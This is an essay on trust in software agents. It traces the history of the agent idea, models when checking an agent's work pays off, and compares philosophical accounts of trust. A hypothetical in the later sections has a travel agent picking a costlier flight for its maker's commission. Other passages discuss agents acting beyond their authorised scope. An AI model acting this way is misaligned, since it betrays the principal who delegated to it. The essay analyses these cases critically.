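# Trust in Software Agents: From Tools People Use to Agents That Act for Them

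## How software came to be seen as an agent

A software agent is a computer program that takes a goal from a person, then chooses and carries out actions on that person's behalf without step-by-step direction. A program that buys a plane ticket after its user types "get me to Lisbon by Tuesday" is a software agent, while an airline's website where the traveller picks the flight herself is not. The idea dates from the 1950s, and companies were selling early attempts by the 1990s. Programs that fit the description well came into wide use only in 2025 and 2026, when AI companies built agents on top of large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can take instructions in ordinary sentences.

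For most of the history of computing, people asked whether a program worked. When they rely on a secretary or a lawyer, they also ask whether they can trust that person. Many designers and researchers think software agents raise this second question too, and some think it becomes the main one. How right they are depends partly on how much these agents differ from earlier programs.

### Software as a tool

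A tool, as the term is used here, acts only when its user operates it, and the user directs each step. To file a document on a desktop computer, for example, a person chooses a folder and drags the document's icon onto it. The computer moves the document but doesn't decide where it should go. The person can see that the document has moved, and she can drag it out again if she picked the wrong folder.

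Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, named this style "direct manipulation" in 1982. He had been talking to people who were unusually fond of their software, and he wanted to know what the programs had in common. *Direct Manipulation*, published the following year, traced their delight to a few features: the object of interest stays visible, actions are quick, small and reversible, and the user acts on the object itself instead of typing commands in a special syntax. His favourite example was driving. A driver who wants to go left turns the wheel left, watches the view change and adjusts. Shneiderman asked readers to imagine instead typing a command to turn left 30 degrees, then another to find out where the car was, which he thought was how much office software of the time worked.

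Software seems to count as an agent more because it makes choices than because it does a lot of work or runs without someone at the controls. Two of Shneiderman's examples show that tools can also do a good deal of work by themselves. In VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet, changing one number immediately updates every total that depends on it. With some industrial robots, an operator holds the robot's "hand" and guides it through a spray-painting job while a computer records the movement, and the robot then repeats the job without the operator. But the accountant fixed the formula and the operator fixed the path, so the software had nothing left to choose.

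### Stating a goal instead

Suppose an employee has to meet a client in Lisbon in three weeks. Booking the trip with software tools would take her dozens of small steps, such as finding the client's message with the address, checking which days are free, comparing flights, typing in the card number and copying the times into her calendar. If she uses an agent, she gives it access to her email, her calendar and a payment card, and asks it in one sentence to book the trip. The agent then has to work out that it needs an address, search her mailbox for it, compare fares, choose a flight and a hotel, and pay. She may see nothing until the confirmation arrives, after the agent has already paid.

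The employee is the agent's principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. She has delegated to the agent. Delegation means handing over a task with the authority to act, while the principal keeps final accountability. If the agent books the wrong week, she has to explain the bill to her employer. A program that only lists ten flights helps her, but she has delegated very little to it because it has no authority to buy one for her.

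In her one-sentence request, she did not mention an airline or a departure time, or say whether avoiding a change in Madrid is worth another forty euros. These choices about how to carry out the request are left to the agent's discretion. Delegation saves effort only if the agent has some discretion, because a principal who spelled out every choice in advance would have done most of the work herself.

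Scope is the set of actions that the principal has authorised, either explicitly or by reasonable implication. Buying a ticket to Lisbon is plainly within scope, and so is reading the client's email to find the address, though she never said so. Moving a staff meeting to allow a cheaper flight is doubtful, and writing to the client to propose another day is probably outside scope. The technical access she granted does not settle these cases, because it can allow much more than she authorised. A mailbox connection that lets a program read an address may also let it send a message, and a card that can pay for a hotel can also pay for a better one.

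### From the "soft robot" to the personal assistant

People have wanted software agents for nearly as long as interactive computing has existed. Alan Kay, a computer scientist who helped develop the graphical interface and later worked at Apple, credited the idea to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In *Alan Kay interviewed for the TV series*, he recalled that McCarthy, in the late 1950s, expected networks to bring people the whole of human knowledge much as utilities bring them electricity. Because nobody could search all of it alone, McCarthy proposed an "advice-taker", an entity that was expert at finding things, though perhaps not as clever as a person, and that would take advice from its user. Kay wrote in a 1984 article that Oliver Selfridge, McCarthy's colleague at MIT, supplied the word "agent" a few years later. Kay called what the two had in mind a "soft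 robot", a program that lives inside the computer's world, works out the details of a goal and asks for advice when it gets stuck.

Apple's short film *Knowledge Navigator* portrayed a software agent as a person. In it, a professor uses a tablet-like computer whose on-screen assistant, Phil, a man in a bow tie, helps him with his messages and research. The film dates from 1987, though some writers give 1989. Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about* is a first-hand account by Bud Colligan, who ran Apple's marketing to universities at the time and paid for the film from his budget. His colleagues made it in six weeks for a speech by Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, at the Educom conference in October 1987, and the general public first saw it at the Macworld show in January 1988. A library record for the recorded speech, Apple's *EDUCOM '87* (1987), also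 lists the Knowledge Navigator among its contents. Colligan says the film had nothing to do with Apple's product plans.

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, tried to build software assistants and argued that direct manipulation should not be the only way to use a computer. Her 1994 article on agents and information overload, quoted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, says that under direct manipulation the user has "to initiate all tasks explicitly and to monitor all events". *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, a 1995 MIT News article, reports her point that users had to make almost one mouse click or menu choice for each thing the computer did, and that as computers took on more tasks, this demanded more time and attention than people had.

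Her alternative was "indirect management", in which the person and the program both start exchanges, watch for events and carry out tasks. The 1994 article made the phrase familiar, but *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) had already used it and credited it to a 1990 work by Kay. Both papers presented the new style as a complement to direct manipulation. Maes went further in *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 piece for *Scientific American*, where she wrote that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation" if untrained people were to use the computers of the future. Some of the agents she foresaw would have the authority to shop.

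An agent needs knowledge of its user before it can choose well for her, and acquiring that knowledge was the hard part. One approach had users write the rules themselves, for instance that any message containing the word "meeting" should go to an assistant. Users then had to notice when a rule would help, write it and keep it up to date. Another had engineers enter large amounts of knowledge about a field by hand, which was expensive and produced a program that could not adapt. Maes and Kozierok had their programs learn by watching the user. Their "mail clerk" stored a description of each message, such as its sender, recipients and subject words, together with what the user did with it. When a new message arrived, the program found the few stored messages most like it and scored the actions the user had taken on them. It proposed the action with the highest score, or performed it without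 asking if its confidence passed a level the user had set.

Maes and Kozierok state two conditions for learning by imitation to work. The user's work had to be repetitive, and the repeated patterns had to differ from person to person, since otherwise an engineer could write one set of rules for everybody. Sorting mail meets both conditions, but a trip to a new city for a client the employee has never visited isn't repetitive, so a program that learned only by imitating her would have had few examples to learn from.

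Shneiderman did not accept that delegation was the way forward. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two public debates between him and Maes. Maes said she called such software an "agent" because it acts for users while they do other things, using what it has stored about their preferences, as a travel agent buys a ticket for a client. She added that people who have too much to do always end up delegating. Shneiderman wanted users to understand what is on the screen and be able to predict what the system will do, because such users are willing to take responsibility for the result. He showed a display that plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. Some odd lines in the plot looked like a bug but turned out to represent a group of young people whom the police had brought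 in on one day, in one county, on the same drugs charge. He said it is hard to program an agent to anticipate everything that the eye can pick up.

That seems right for work in which people do not yet know what they are looking for. It is less convincing for the Lisbon trip, because the employee wants to avoid the chore of looking through every flight.

An accident at one of the debates gave Shneiderman a better example. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. During the session a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, took pictures with it, and nearly all of them were useless. Wexelblat did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame, so it had focused on the poster behind the speakers. The focusing distance was the only decision left to the camera, and that was enough to spoil the pictures. Shneiderman thought some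 of the blame was his own for giving poor instructions, some perhaps Wexelblat's, and some perhaps the manufacturer's.

### Two things that "agent" can mean

Part of the trouble in these arguments came from the word "agent" itself. Thomas Erickson, an interface designer then at Apple, noticed that people used it for two separate things and often confused them. In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, he used "adaptive functionality" to mean that a program notices events, interprets them and responds without direct human control. He reserved "agent metaphor" for presenting a program to its user as an animate being, such as a butler or a parrot, regardless of how the program works.

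Software often acts on its own without being presented as a character. In one of Apple's buildings, an energy system switched off the lights outside working hours. Erickson was there one Saturday evening when the lights went out on a six-year-old girl and her father. She asked who had turned them off, and her father said the computer had. She then asked whether he had done it, and after someone switched the lights back on, she told him to make the computer do it again. She had assumed that people start things and computers do not, and there was no face or voice to explain why the lights had gone out. Her father could not command the system either, because it acted for whoever ran the building. Erickson's other example is an appointment program. It might appear on the screen as an electronic secretary, but the same rules could run behind a plain shared calendar that offers other people only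 the slots its owner would accept.

Phil is the usual example of a character without autonomy, since an actor played him and there was no working program behind him. Within the film's story, though, Phil is about as autonomous as an assistant can be. A clearer example is a talking face that Erickson describes from an experiment by other researchers. It read survey questions aloud while people typed their answers, so it looked like somebody but had no decisions to make. Such faces do affect how people behave, but that is a question about presentation and needs its own evidence.

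Erickson held that a program's autonomy and its appearance cause different problems. Autonomy causes trouble however the program looks. His best example is the "undo" command, which works well in direct manipulation because the user took the last action and knows what it was. When a program acts on its own, the user may not notice for some time, may see only a side effect, and may not know where to find the setting that caused it. Someone trying to control the lights on the fourth floor will struggle to find the right setting if the system's records describe the event as the shutdown of a power subsystem.

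He still thought designers should keep the characters. People expect objects on a screen to be passive and stay where they put them, and a folder that began collecting documents by itself would spoil that expectation for every other folder. He preferred to leave folders passive and give self-starting behaviour to things that look like agents, so that users can tell by looking which things may act on their own.

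### Disappointment, and a second start

The agent products of the 1990s mostly fell short. Maes wrote in *Intelligent Software* that the agents then on sale "barely justify the name", since they typically just followed rules that a user had specified. The best-known failure was Clippit, usually called Clippy, an animated paperclip that Microsoft added to Office in 1997. When it detected certain patterns, such as a line beginning with "Dear", it interrupted the user to offer help with a letter. Many users found it maddening. Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007. In Erickson's terms, Clippy had a great deal of character but very little to do, since users could not leave it to write a letter on its own.

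These programs lacked general knowledge. Maes observed that engineers had codified many narrow fields but had never managed to build the base of common sense that an agent would need outside them. Booking a trip constantly requires such knowledge. An agent must know that a traveler whose flight lands at noon can't make a noon lunch, and it may have to work out which city a restaurant is in when the invitation doesn't say.

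Large language models supplied much of this, though unevenly, and could also take a goal in plain words. In the usual design, the model receives the goal and a record of everything done so far, and produces the next action, such as a search of the mailbox. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model outputs a signal that the task is complete. In *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*, the programmer Willison (2024) was struck by how close the newest demonstrations had come to Apple's film. He had come across the film while arguing about whether "agents" had any useful meaning.

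In late 2026, agents of this kind browse websites, fill in forms, buy things, write and run code, and send messages in their users' names. People now hand each kind of step in the Lisbon trip to software, though an agent that can perform every step may still book the wrong flight. Unlike a spreadsheet user, the employee also has to decide whether to let the agent pay or have it stop and show her the booking first.

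## Why acting on someone's behalf raises the question of trust

If the agent books the Lisbon trip and pays without asking, the employee avoids the whole chore but may find the wrong flight on her employer's card. If it stops and shows her the booking, she has to go back over the dates, fares and addresses, which is most of the chore. The case for thinking that trust matters more with agents than with tools starts from her position. It has four premises and a conclusion:

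1. A tool's effects follow from the user's own actions, and she sees them at once.
2. An agent acts while nobody is watching, and it has discretion over how to do the task.
3. Checking everything the agent does uses up the time that delegation was meant to save.
4. The user bears the consequences of the agent's mistakes.
5. Delegation therefore pays only where the user can depend on the agent without checking all of its work.

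"Depend on" is deliberately neutral here, because philosophers disagree about whether a person can trust software or only rely on it.

The conclusion needs all three premises about agents. Suppose a program picks background music while its owner cooks. It acts unobserved and with discretion, and checking its choices in advance would take longer than picking the songs herself. But a bad song only annoys her for three minutes, so she has little reason to ask how far she can depend on the program. If the employee instead watches every page the travel agent opens, she can stop it before it pays for the wrong week, but she can't do anything else in the meantime.

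### Manipulating tools and managing agents

Alan Kay contrasted tools with agents long before agents worked well. In a 1990 television interview, he described tools as extensions of the gesture: "Tools are things that you watch while you manipulate them." An agent instead watches its user, who manages it. Kay said that nearly all agents in history had been people, though he allowed for sheepdogs and perhaps thermostats, since a thermostat takes on the goal of keeping a room at the temperature its owner wants. He thought software agents needn't be as clever as people. The most important thing was that they could take on some goals and deal with them while their owner was away.

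Kay's example was a program, built about ten years earlier, that assembled a personal newspaper. It searched dozens of news sources overnight for stories its reader would care about, and it could put a cancelled meeting on the front page next to news of a war. Kay said the program didn't need great intelligence and that its main strength was being able to work around the clock.

The newspaper also shows why an agent's work can be hard to check. At breakfast the reader can tell whether the stories the program chose interest her, but she can't see the ones it passed over. To find out whether it missed something important, she would have to redo the whole job by searching the same sources herself. The Lisbon booking has the same problem. The employee can check in a minute that the ticket has the right city and dates, but the ticket doesn't show whether a better flight was available.

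Kay's strongest statement about trust comes from his chapter in *The Art of Human-Computer Interface Design*, a 1990 collection edited by Brenda Laurel. As Parry summarises it in *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents*, Kay held that people care most about how "trustable" an agent is, and less about how powerful it is. In Kay's view, the agent has to explain itself well enough for its user to be confident that it is working for her and is not an escaped genie. He also predicted that agents would spread quickly where mistakes are easy to undo, and slowly where they are hard or impossible to undo.

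Kay (1989) ends *User Interface* with a list of what we communicate with through a computer: ourselves, our tools, our colleagues and our agents. He observed that personal computing had so far concentrated on the first two. He admitted that managing complex processes is less glamorous than being a hero with a sword, but he credited management with creating civilisation. In a 1991 article that Müller-Prove quotes in *Alan Kay Media Center*, he went further and predicted that agents would take on their owner's goals, confer with her about strategy and "by reasoning, fabricate goals of their own". An agent can't do much without setting some goals itself, though the idea sounds alarming. The travel agent, for example, has to set itself the goal of finding the client's address.

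Parry thinks the forecast about undoing mistakes has held up remarkably well, because programs that complete a programmer's code spread fast while autonomous decisions in healthcare and finance remain constrained. He attributes the difference to reversibility and trust rather than technical capability. The examples fit, but they don't rule out other explanations. Heavy regulation could also explain the constraints in medicine and finance. Programmers can also test code automatically, which makes an agent's mistakes easy to find as well as easy to undo. These are separate advantages, since an undo command doesn't help a traveller who discovers the mistake at the airport.

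### What delegation costs

Handing work to another person also has drawbacks. Interface researchers Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis described them in *Delegating to Software Agents* (1997), drawing on studies of how managers delegate to people. Someone who delegates has to communicate what she wants, which may take several exchanges, has to trust whoever takes on the task, and has to keep some control over how well it is done. People often keep work they could hand over, and designers who assume that users will be glad to delegate can easily overlook why.

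Some made-up numbers show how these costs compare. Suppose the Lisbon booking takes 30 minutes by hand. Explaining it to an agent takes 5 minutes and checking the result takes 20. An error that nobody catches costs the equivalent of 200 minutes, once the employee has changed the tickets, apologised to the client and explained the bill. Suppose also that checking catches every error and that correcting an error takes no extra time. If *p* is the probability that the agent makes an error, her options cost:

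- 30 minutes if she books the trip herself,
- 5 + 20 = 25 minutes if she delegates and checks,
- 5 + 200*p* minutes, on average, if she delegates and doesn't check.

Not checking takes less time on average than checking when *p* is below 10%, because 5 + 200*p* is then less than 25. Delegating without checking takes her 9 minutes on average if the agent errs in 2% of bookings, but 35 minutes if it errs in 15%, which is longer than booking the trip herself would take.

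If *p* is the probability of an error, *c* is the time needed for checking, and *L* is the loss from an undetected error, relying on the work unchecked is better than checking it when *p* is less than *c*/*L*. Delegating, with or without checking, is worthwhile only if the time spent explaining the task plus the smaller of *c* and *pL* is less than the time the task takes by hand. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

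| Change to the example | Not checking is cheapest if the error rate is below | Above that rate, it is cheapest to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | delegate and check |
| An undetected error costs 2,000 minutes | 1% | delegate and check |
| An undetected error costs 20 minutes | 100% | (no higher rate exists) |
| Checking takes 2 minutes | 1% | delegate and check |
| Checking takes 40 minutes | 12.5% | do it by hand |
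| Checking misses one error in five | 12.5% | do it by hand |
| Explaining takes 15 minutes | 7.5% | do it by hand |
| The task takes 10 minutes by hand | 2.5% | do it by hand |

The premise that checking uses up the time saved by delegating is a little too strong. In the original example, delegating saves at most 25 minutes and checking takes 20, so the employee can still gain 5 minutes with an agent she doesn't trust at all. Checking cancels the whole gain only if it takes 25 minutes or more. Some tasks do take that long to check, probably including the personal newspaper. For those tasks, the conclusion holds that she should do the work herself unless she can depend on the agent without checking everything.

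Imperfect checking has the same effect. If the employee overlooks one error in five, she spends 20 minutes on checking and still carries a fifth of the risk. She would do better to delegate without checking if the agent's error rate is below 12.5%, and to do the work herself if it is higher, so checking is never the best choice. Correcting mistakes takes time too. If she has to spend 30 minutes redoing each faulty booking from scratch, checked delegation is no longer worthwhile once the agent gets more than about one booking in six wrong.

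She can also check only part of the agent's work. Suppose a two-minute look at the city, the dates and the total price catches half of the errors. Delegating with this quick look takes 7 + 100*p* minutes on average. At an error rate of 10%, that is 17 minutes, compared with 25 for either a full check or no check. The quick look is the best of the three options when the error rate is between 2% and 18%, which probably covers many real cases. This is also why the conclusion is about checking *all* of the agent's work. Depending on an agent usually involves deciding which parts of its work to check.

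All of this assumes that the employee knows the error rate, which she has to learn somehow. Erickson describes DowQuest, a news search service from around 1990 that accepted questions in plain English. The first list of results usually included some plainly irrelevant articles. A few users decided the system was no good and never tried it again, although its most useful feature came at the next step, when they could pick a good article and ask for more like it. Erickson thought their reaction would have been perfectly reasonable with conventional software, since people should reject a spreadsheet that adds incorrectly. A spreadsheet that gets one sum wrong will get that sum wrong every time, but one bad result from a program that works by statistical matching is much weaker evidence about the next result.

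Good results can mislead as well. If an agent gets one booking in ten wrong, and its errors are independent of one another, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 29 bookings without a mistake. So the employee would need about 29 faultless trips before she could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 10%. If an error loses her 2,000 minutes, she needs the rate to be below 1%, and to be equally confident of that she would need about 300 faultless trips. Few people book 300 trips in a career, and the company that runs the agent may well replace the underlying model long before then. Pattie Maes made the same point in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, from which Elon University keeps extracts: "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time." She added that agents could shorten the wait by drawing on shared libraries of experience, since her group had found that separate agents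 were learning the same things.

For the argument to work, the user must also bear the 200 minutes. Maes expected that this would sometimes happen. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI agents are here. How much should we let them do?*, the problems she foresaw in 1995 included an agent "purchasing something you don't want on your behalf". In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, Shneiderman complained that promoters of agents usually avoid discussing who is responsible for failures, and that their designs rarely let users monitor the agent's performance. He contrasted this with financial, medical and military systems, whose operators accept responsibility for what the computer does and whose designers therefore give them detailed feedback.

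The person who delegates doesn't have to bear all the consequences, though. An airline that allows free cancellation for 24 hours takes on part of the loss, and so would an agent company that paid for its product's mistakes. Either arrangement would let the employee depend on a less reliable agent, but it wouldn't help the client who waited in the restaurant, who bears some of the consequences without having delegated anything.

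### Tools that need trust

Ken Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* raises an objection to the first premise. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the lecture when he accepted the Turing Award and published it in 1984. It is about the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the instructions a machine runs. A compiler is an ordinary tool, which a programmer uses much as a carpenter uses a saw. She gives it source code and gets back a program that should do what the code says.

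Thompson explained how to plant a trap in a compiler. He first altered one so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and, whenever it translated that code, added a second password known only to him. Anybody who read the compiler's source code would have found this trick, so he added another. Programmers use the existing version of a compiler to translate the source code of the next. Thompson made his compiler recognise its own source code as well, and insert both tricks whenever it translated it. He could then delete every trace of them from the source code. A programmer could read the source code of the login program and the compiler line by line, find nothing wrong, translate both again, and still end up with a system that let Thompson in.

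In "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely write themselves, and that no amount of examining source code will protect them. He suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software.

This shows that the first premise is false as stated. The programmer who uses Thompson's compiler directs each step and sees the result she expects, but the program also has an effect that she neither intended nor can see. People depend on the makers of their tools all the time, and less sinister cases are common. A spreadsheet can contain a faulty function, and a driver relies on brakes whose workings she has never examined.

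Tools and agents still differ in what their users depend on. Thompson's compiler is dangerous because somebody made it do the wrong thing, and it does the same wrong thing every time, so one competent investigator can check it for everyone who uses that version. David A. Wheeler described a way to do this in 2005. The investigator compiles the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If nothing is wrong, the two should be identical. No such comparison can show whether an agent will choose well for the employee, because there is no correct output to compare with. The right flight depends on her meeting, her budget and how she feels about a 5 a.m. start, and it will be different next month.

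An example from Shneiderman suggests how to correct the first premise. Turning the key in a car's ignition sets off complex algorithms in the engine's computer, which may adjust to the temperature and the air pressure. The driver sees none of this, but she can rely on the ignition because the same action always starts the car. So the premise should say that a tool's *intended* effects follow predictably from what its user does, and that she can usually see whether they happened. Thompson's argument does not refute this version. The employee has to depend on the makers of her agent just as she depends on the makers of her spreadsheet, but with the agent she also depends on a series of choices that nobody has made yet.

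### Whether security could take the place of trust

Engineers might hope to avoid the question of trust by restricting what an agent can do. The employee could give it a card with a 400-euro limit and let it read her email but not send any, and buy only from an approved travel site. The agent could then do little harm, whatever it chose to do.

Restrictions like these are a matter of security, which establishes who is acting and what that party may do. Trust concerns whether the agent will choose well among the actions it is allowed to take. With a card limit of 400 euros, an agent could buy any flight to Lisbon under that price, including one that lands after the meeting or one with a nine-hour wait in Madrid. Similarly, a human assistant with a company card can follow every spending rule and still be bad at the job.

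The employee could tighten the restrictions until only good choices remained, by allowing one airline, one day and one range of departure times. But she would then have to specify every choice in advance, so delegating would save her almost no work.

Security reduces the amount of trust needed. If the spending limit and a refundable fare cut the loss from an undetected error from 200 minutes to 50, the employee can skip the full check with any agent that errs less than 40% of the time, instead of less than 10%. That is a large gain for very little effort, so it makes sense to put limits on even an agent that seems reliable. These measures reduce the harm from errors, but the agent still has discretion, and removing that would defeat the purpose of delegating.

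Security restrictions also work better against some errors than others. A card limit caps how much money the employee can lose, but it doesn't limit the harm of missing the meeting, because the agent could buy a cheap ticket that gets the employee there too late.

### Whether better interfaces could make delegation unnecessary

Shneiderman argued that if people could do the work quickly and pleasantly themselves, they wouldn't need to delegate it, and the question of trust would hardly come up. He also doubted that a computer could easily work out what a user wants, or that vague statements of a goal usually lead to good results.

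His laboratory had built the sort of interface he wanted instead. FilmFinder showed films as small rectangles, coloured by type of film and arranged from left to right by year and bottom to top by popularity in video stores. The user moved sliders to narrow the selection, and the display changed immediately. HomeFinder did something similar for houses. Shneiderman reported that people found information faster with these displays than by typing questions in ordinary language. The systems that answered such questions in the early 1990s were poor, so the comparison is weak evidence about present-day language models. But the design is still good. An employee who could see every flight to Lisbon plotted by price and arrival time might pick one in under a minute, and she would notice that ten more euros would save her three hours.

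For repetitive work, Shneiderman wanted people to program the computer by showing it what to do, as they do with a spray-painting robot or the preset buttons on a car radio. He was more doubtful about programs that guess what the user wants. Allen Cypher's EAGER system monitored its user's actions. When it detected two similar sequences, a small smiling cat appeared and offered to continue. Cypher tested it with seven people and had encouraging results on two tasks, but the approach was difficult to extend to others. Shneiderman warned that users soon distrust a system that guesses wrong even occasionally, because they have to stop, find out what has happened and worry about what will happen next. He thought asking permission first helps, but the interruptions can also be annoying.

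Shneiderman cited pilots who switch off the autopilot and owners of video recorders who don't believe they can set the machine to record a later programme as evidence that people avoid complicated and unpredictable systems. The video recorder seems to be evidence for the other side. It recorded whatever channel and time its owner entered, without guessing or adapting, which is the kind of explicit control that Shneiderman recommended. People gave up because they found it too hard to state what they wanted in the machine's terms. Many of them would have been happy to say "record the film tonight" to something that understood them.

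Better interfaces weaken the case for delegating because they make the task quicker to do by hand. If a good display cut the booking from 30 minutes to 10, the employee should delegate only to an agent that errs less than 2.5% of the time, and she should never delegate if she would then spend 20 minutes checking the result. But the flight display speeds up only one part of her work. Even if every other step had an excellent interface, she would still have to go through them one after another. Making tasks more pleasant doesn't help much with the problem Maes started from, which was that people have too many tasks.

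In his 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation*, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". He thought it would help decide whether the coming information networks turned out much better or much worse than television. He argued that people who believe a program is intelligent adapt to it by simplifying their requests and lowering their expectations, and then give the program credit for understanding them. In his view, the program's model of a user's interests is a caricature, and a user who sees the world through the program's selections gets a caricature of the world as well.

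If Lanier is right, the break-even calculation has a serious weakness. In that calculation, an error is a result the user would reject if she saw it. Suppose a woman has read a personal newspaper for two years and has slowly lost interest in everything the program leaves out. She now approves of nearly every edition, so the measured error rate has fallen towards zero. By the rule, she should stop checking, although the newspaper may be no better than before and she may be worse informed. Checking can't help her, because she would judge the newspaper by her changed interests.

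How much this matters depends on the task. If the employee misses her noon meeting on Tuesday because of her travel agent's booking, she will know the agent failed, whatever she has come to expect from it. When an agent picks her news, her music or people she might like to meet, she rarely has such a clear way to tell that it chose badly. Lanier was writing mostly about information and culture, where his objection is strongest. It gives people a reason to keep choosing some things themselves, even when an agent would save them time and never seem to make a mistake, but it doesn't show that they should book their own flights.

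Shneiderman and Maes may have disagreed less than the debate format suggested. Ranjay Krishna, who has taught the published debate at the University of Washington, asks in his course slides whether their views really conflict. In the debate, Maes said that users must be able to understand what an agent does and must never feel that they have lost control of it, which is close to what Shneiderman required. In her later interview on the MIT Media Lab site, she was still optimistic about agents but criticised the engineers who build them on much the same grounds, calling them "extremely naive" about how people interact with computers. She warned that their recklessness could bring on another "AI winter", a period when interest and funding largely disappear.

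A good interface also makes an agent's work quicker to check, so the two approaches work well together. The travel agent could finish by showing the employee one screen, with the chosen flight marked among all the others, the arrival time next to the meeting time, and the hotel and the client's address on the same map. If that cut a full check from 20 minutes to 2, checking would be worth her time even if the agent got only one booking in fifty wrong.

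## Whether software can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers think people are mistaken, strictly speaking, when they say they trust their phone's calendar. On this view, a person can trust a friend or a doctor but can only rely on a calendar. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, whatever one thinks of its motives. Trust is supposed to involve something more, but philosophers disagree about what.

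Two invented cases make the argument concrete. In one, a man sets his thermostat to 12 degrees and goes away for a week in January. The thermostat fails, the house freezes and a pipe bursts. In the other, the employee's agent books her a 290-euro flight to Lisbon with a change in Madrid, although a direct flight at a better time costs 240 euros. It chooses the worse flight because the agent's maker earns a commission on it. Both people have lost something by depending on software, but it is less clear who, if anyone, has betrayed them.

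### Betrayal and disappointment

In *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 article that set the terms for most later work, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by what happens when each fails. Someone who breaks our trust betrays us, or at least lets us down, while someone we merely relied on can only disappoint us. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, he might have disappointed his neighbours, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were only counting on habits that had nothing to do with them.

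People can also keep relying on others after they have stopped trusting them. Baier imagines a shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have to keep buying there, and they may count on new security guards to deter poisoners. But they no longer rely on their fellow shoppers' good will, so in her view they no longer trust them. She defines trust as accepting that someone could harm us through ill will or a lack of good will, while not expecting them to.

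We take this risk because we can't look after everything we value by ourselves, and anyone close enough to a thing to look after it can also damage it. Baier therefore treats trusting as a kind of entrusting, in which one person trusts another with something she values and the other usually has some discretion over how to care for it. That discretion has limits, which normal people can pick up without being told. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has been untrustworthy, even if he meant well.

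Most of this describes the Lisbon trip well. The employee entrusts her money and her plans for Tuesday to an agent, leaves it discretion and expects it to stay within scope. But trust also involves good will, and it isn't obvious that the agent has any. The thermostat's owner is in the same position as Kant's neighbours. He relied on the thermostat's regular behaviour, which stopped one cold week.

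### What trust might add to reliance

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. The person who trusts accepts a risk and counts on the other party to be competent and willing. Philosophers disagree mainly about why the other party should be willing.

Critics of Baier's answer say that people often trust without expecting good will. A patient may trust a surgeon she has never met simply because she expects professional conduct. Counting on good will is also not always trust, since a confidence trickster counts on his victim's kindness without trusting her. In 1996 the philosopher Karen Jones repaired the account by adding that the trusted person should be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Jones later gave up good will altogether, because it was too narrow if it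 meant friendly feeling and explained very little if it meant any decent motive. She kept the idea that a trustworthy person treats the fact that others are counting on her as a reason to come through. Pettit (2004) takes a similar view in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*. He holds that trusting someone means showing that one relies on them and expecting this to give them more reason to prove reliable.

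Russell Hardin, a political theorist, explained trustworthiness by self-interest instead. On his account, trustworthy people want to keep a relationship going, so they make the other person's interests part of their own. The standard objection concerns a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He attends to all their interests that affect whether they stay, but ignores the one they don't know he is violating. By Hardin's account, he seems trustworthy, but the women would surely disagree if they knew why he treats them well.

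The commission case has the same structure. The company wants to keep the employee as a customer, so it has a good reason to get her to Lisbon in time for her meeting. It has much less reason to save her 50 euros when she will never see the cheaper fare. If wanting to keep a customer were enough to make a company trustworthy, this one would count as trustworthy for as long as it kept the commission hidden.

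Katherine Hawley's account seems to handle the case better. She held that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it. Their motive doesn't matter. Hawley's partner might come to rely on her to cook every evening, but if she never committed to it, he has no grounds for feeling betrayed when she stops. By this standard, a company that advertises an agent that "finds the best flight for you" makes a commitment, and breaks it if the agent favours airlines that pay commission. If the company had clearly disclosed this at the start, the employee might dislike the arrangement, but she could hardly call it a betrayal.

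Hawley's account also has a counterexample, from Andrew Kirton. An enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk was struggling in the water while the officers sat fairly safely in lifeboats. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. They saved the officers first, and he felt betrayed by them, although they had kept their commitment.

None of these accounts implies that the thermostat betrayed its owner, since it has no good will, no interest in the relationship and no commitments. The manufacturer might have betrayed the owner if it knew about a fault and kept quiet, but nobody betrayed the owner if the device simply wore out after fifteen years.

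### Ryan's argument against trusting AI

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The group applied the word "trustworthy" to the technology itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that calling the technology trustworthy is a mistake, because AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust.

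Ryan sorts accounts of trust into three families. On a rational account, to trust someone is to predict that they will do what one needs. On an affective account, one also expects them to act from good will. On a normative account, one instead holds that they *ought* to do it, and it must be appropriate to blame them if they don't. Ryan accepts that AI satisfies the rational account, since it can be competent and people can be confident in it and vulnerable to what it does. But he thinks that predicting what someone will do is only a way of relying on them. He adapts an existing example about a sexist employer who behaves well because he fears the law. The employer's staff can predict his behavior but have no reason to trust him.

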